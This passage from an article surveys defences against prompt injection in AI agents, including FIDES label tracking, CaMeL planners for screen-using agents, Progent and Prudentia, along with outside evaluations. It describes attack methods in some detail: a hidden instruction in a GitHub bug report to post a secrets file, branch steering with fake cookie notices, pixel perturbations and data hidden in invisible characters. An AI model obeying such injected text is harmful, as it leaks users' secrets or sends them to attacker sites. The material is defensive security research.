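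Costa and colleagues prove that label tracking can stop confidential data from flowing directly to places where an outsider could read it. The proof doesn't cover what an outsider can infer from the order in which the agent uses its tools. They chose this weaker guarantee because one that also covered such inferences would have ruled out almost any public action after the agent had read something confidential.

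In the researchers' AgentDojo tests with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its policies switched off, and none with them on. The researchers checked AgentDojo's scoring by hand and excluded some attacks that it had counted as successful, including ones that only altered text, so the zero does not measure whether FIDES prevents false summaries.

The next table shows how many tasks the agents completed when nobody attacked them. The last column gives the share of tasks in which the agent must read data before it can decide what to do.

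| Environment | Ordinary agent | FIDES with policies | Tasks that depend on the data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Office work | 75.0% | 59.0% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 41.0% | 10.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 52.5% | 43.8% |
| Team chat | 93.3% | 47.6% | 42.9% |

The losses have two causes. In the travel tasks, GPT-4o often mishandled the hidden values, and switching to OpenAI's o1, which is better at reasoning, raised the figure from 41% to 68%. A better model helps much less in banking, where many tasks require the agent to follow instructions in a file, such as an instruction to schedule a payment. The policy engine cannot distinguish a bill that the user wants paid from a forged one, so it blocks both.

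### Agents that operate a screen

CaMeL's planner has to foresee every step, which is much harder if the agent works by viewing screenshots and clicking. Foerster and colleagues had the planner write programs with many branches, such as one for when a cookie notice appears and one for when it doesn't. The programs averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 on AgentDojo. The resulting agent kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models, although some small open models did better with the design than without it.

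It also remained open to an attack that the researchers call branch steering. An attacker places an advertisement that looks like a cookie notice. The quarantined model reports that there is a notice and where to click, and the program follows the branch that the planner wrote for real cookie notices, which takes the agent to the attacker's website. A policy can't easily prevent this, because the same click may log the user in or delete a file, depending on what is on the screen.

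The researchers also compared the screenshot with the page's underlying code and used a second model to check the target, but neither check is guaranteed to work. An attacker can write the fake notice into the code as well, and can make a false target look right through small changes to an advertisement's pixels, computed from the gradient. The agent's final defence therefore depends on an image model, which has all the weaknesses of image classifiers.

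*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) tested how a separate planner affects usefulness, with GPT-5 as the planner and two open models to read the screen. Completion on 361 tasks rose by 8.6 percentage points with the smaller model but only 2.5 with the larger one, which did worse in three applications, including the web browser. Some of the gain presumably came from adding GPT-5. A planner that can't see the screen may also hold back a screen-reading model that could have worked out the steps itself.

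### Writing the policies and approving the exceptions

In May 2026, Microsoft added FIDES, an experimental feature, to Agent Framework, its toolkit for developers. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes an agent that sorts bug reports on the software platform GitHub. One public report contains a hidden instruction to read a file of secrets and post it as a comment. Even if the model follows the instruction and reads the file, the software blocks the comment or asks the user, because the file is labelled "private" and the comment tool accepts only public data.

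This protection depends on complete and correct labels. The May release treats data from an unlabelled tool as trusted and public, so a single omission can let an attack through without warning. Microsoft has asked users whether it should reverse this default. Doing so would be safer, but agents with incomplete labels would then stop working or constantly ask for approval.

Labelling can take a lot of work. Microsoft also offers a gateway that adds labels to existing services, but it says that for each tool in a new service, a developer has to describe the format of the results, write a function that computes their labels, and write or choose a policy. GitHub's service now has an option to label its data, which marks content from public repositories as untrusted and content from private ones as trusted. This rule is simple, but hostile text that an employee copies into a private repository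 would be marked as trusted.

Willison doubts that ordinary users could manage such policies, since he finds similar ones hard to write after two decades in application security. He is equally worried about approvals, because people who have to confirm every action start saying yes to everything. Even the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing email when he was jet-lagged. A careful user can also miss an attack. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that a draft email may carry stolen data in invisible characters.

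Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, accept that deterministic defences can reduce task completion by up to 30%, but argue that the comparison is unfair because it gives the undefended agent credit for actions that a real product would ask the user to confirm. An agent with labels needs approval only when it can't show that an action complies with the policy. In their AgentDojo tests, labels alone cut the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 with no loss of completed tasks. Their own agent, Prudentia, which takes the policies into account when planning, cut approvals by a factor of up to 1.9.

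Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a text instead of for each action, so an email that lists ten jobs needs one approval instead of ten. But if the user overlooks a hidden eleventh job, the agent will carry it out too. The study counted approvals when nobody was attacking and assumed that the user would agree, so it doesn't show how many attacks people would catch.

### Outside tests

Few people besides the designers have tested these systems, and the results conflict. Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a company building a similar product, tested Progent, which checks each tool call against rules that a language model writes for the task. With a small open model as the agent, Progent reduced the success rate of AgentDojo's standard attack from 25.8% to 4.2%. The testers then disguised the malicious step as a harmless, authorised one, hoping that the rule-writing model would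 permit it, but this attack succeeded only 2.6% of the time.

They warn against reading much into that figure. The gentler wording may simply have made the agent less likely to obey. They also tried only one hand-made attack, and the study was not peer reviewed. Progent also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1% and required about 15 times as many calls to the language model.

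*INFUSE* (2026) reports a much worse result. Neither Progent nor a control modelled on CaMeL reduced successful attacks by an amount the researchers could distinguish from chance. Progent also cut completed tasks by 64% to 75% on three of the four models for which they measured this. Meta SecAlign, the trained defence that adaptive attackers had broken a year earlier, was the only added defence with a measurable benefit.

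The control only checked the commands that the agent sent to the operating system. It lacked CaMeL's interpreter and quarantined model, so the result doesn't refute CaMeL, and *INFUSE* doesn't claim that it does. A single command can read files, send data or install a program, so a rule broad enough for the user's task may leave an attacker many options. But many coding agents work through such commands, and a developer who adds a simplified version of CaMeL to one of these agents can't assume that CaMeL's guarantees still hold.

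### Whether the vulnerability is gone or only confined

Supporters of these designs compare prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form reaches a database as a command. According to Narisetty and colleagues, developers solved that problem by fixing the structure of each database command before inserting the user's text, rather than by getting better at recognising malicious text. The inserted text could then no longer act as a command. In much the same way, CaMeL fixes its program before handling untrusted text. On this view, the decision system is the whole agent, which can't take an action outside its plan, so it doesn't matter that the quarantined model is still easy to fool. Similarly, a lender who verifies incomes can keep using a formula that invented incomes would fool.

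The comparison with databases fails when the text is supposed to influence the action. A database never needs to execute what a customer types into the name field, but people want agents to read emails and act on them. Narisetty and colleagues call such tasks the deepest open problem in the field. The current answer is to ask the user, who may be tired or deceived. The danger from false text also grows as people act on more of what agents write. If a manager reads a doctored summary and makes the payment himself, the attacker succeeds without the agent taking any forbidden action. CaMeL's designers say that prompt injection is not solved.

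Both views are right about different tasks. If the user's request determines the steps, the design prevents an attacker from adding others, so the attacker can alter only the values used in those steps. If the steps depend on what an outsider wrote, the design can only block the task, leave the decision to the user or let the text have some influence. Training still helps in both cases, because a quarantined model that resists injections will return fewer false addresses and write fewer false summaries. When it does fail, it has no tools to delete the user's files.
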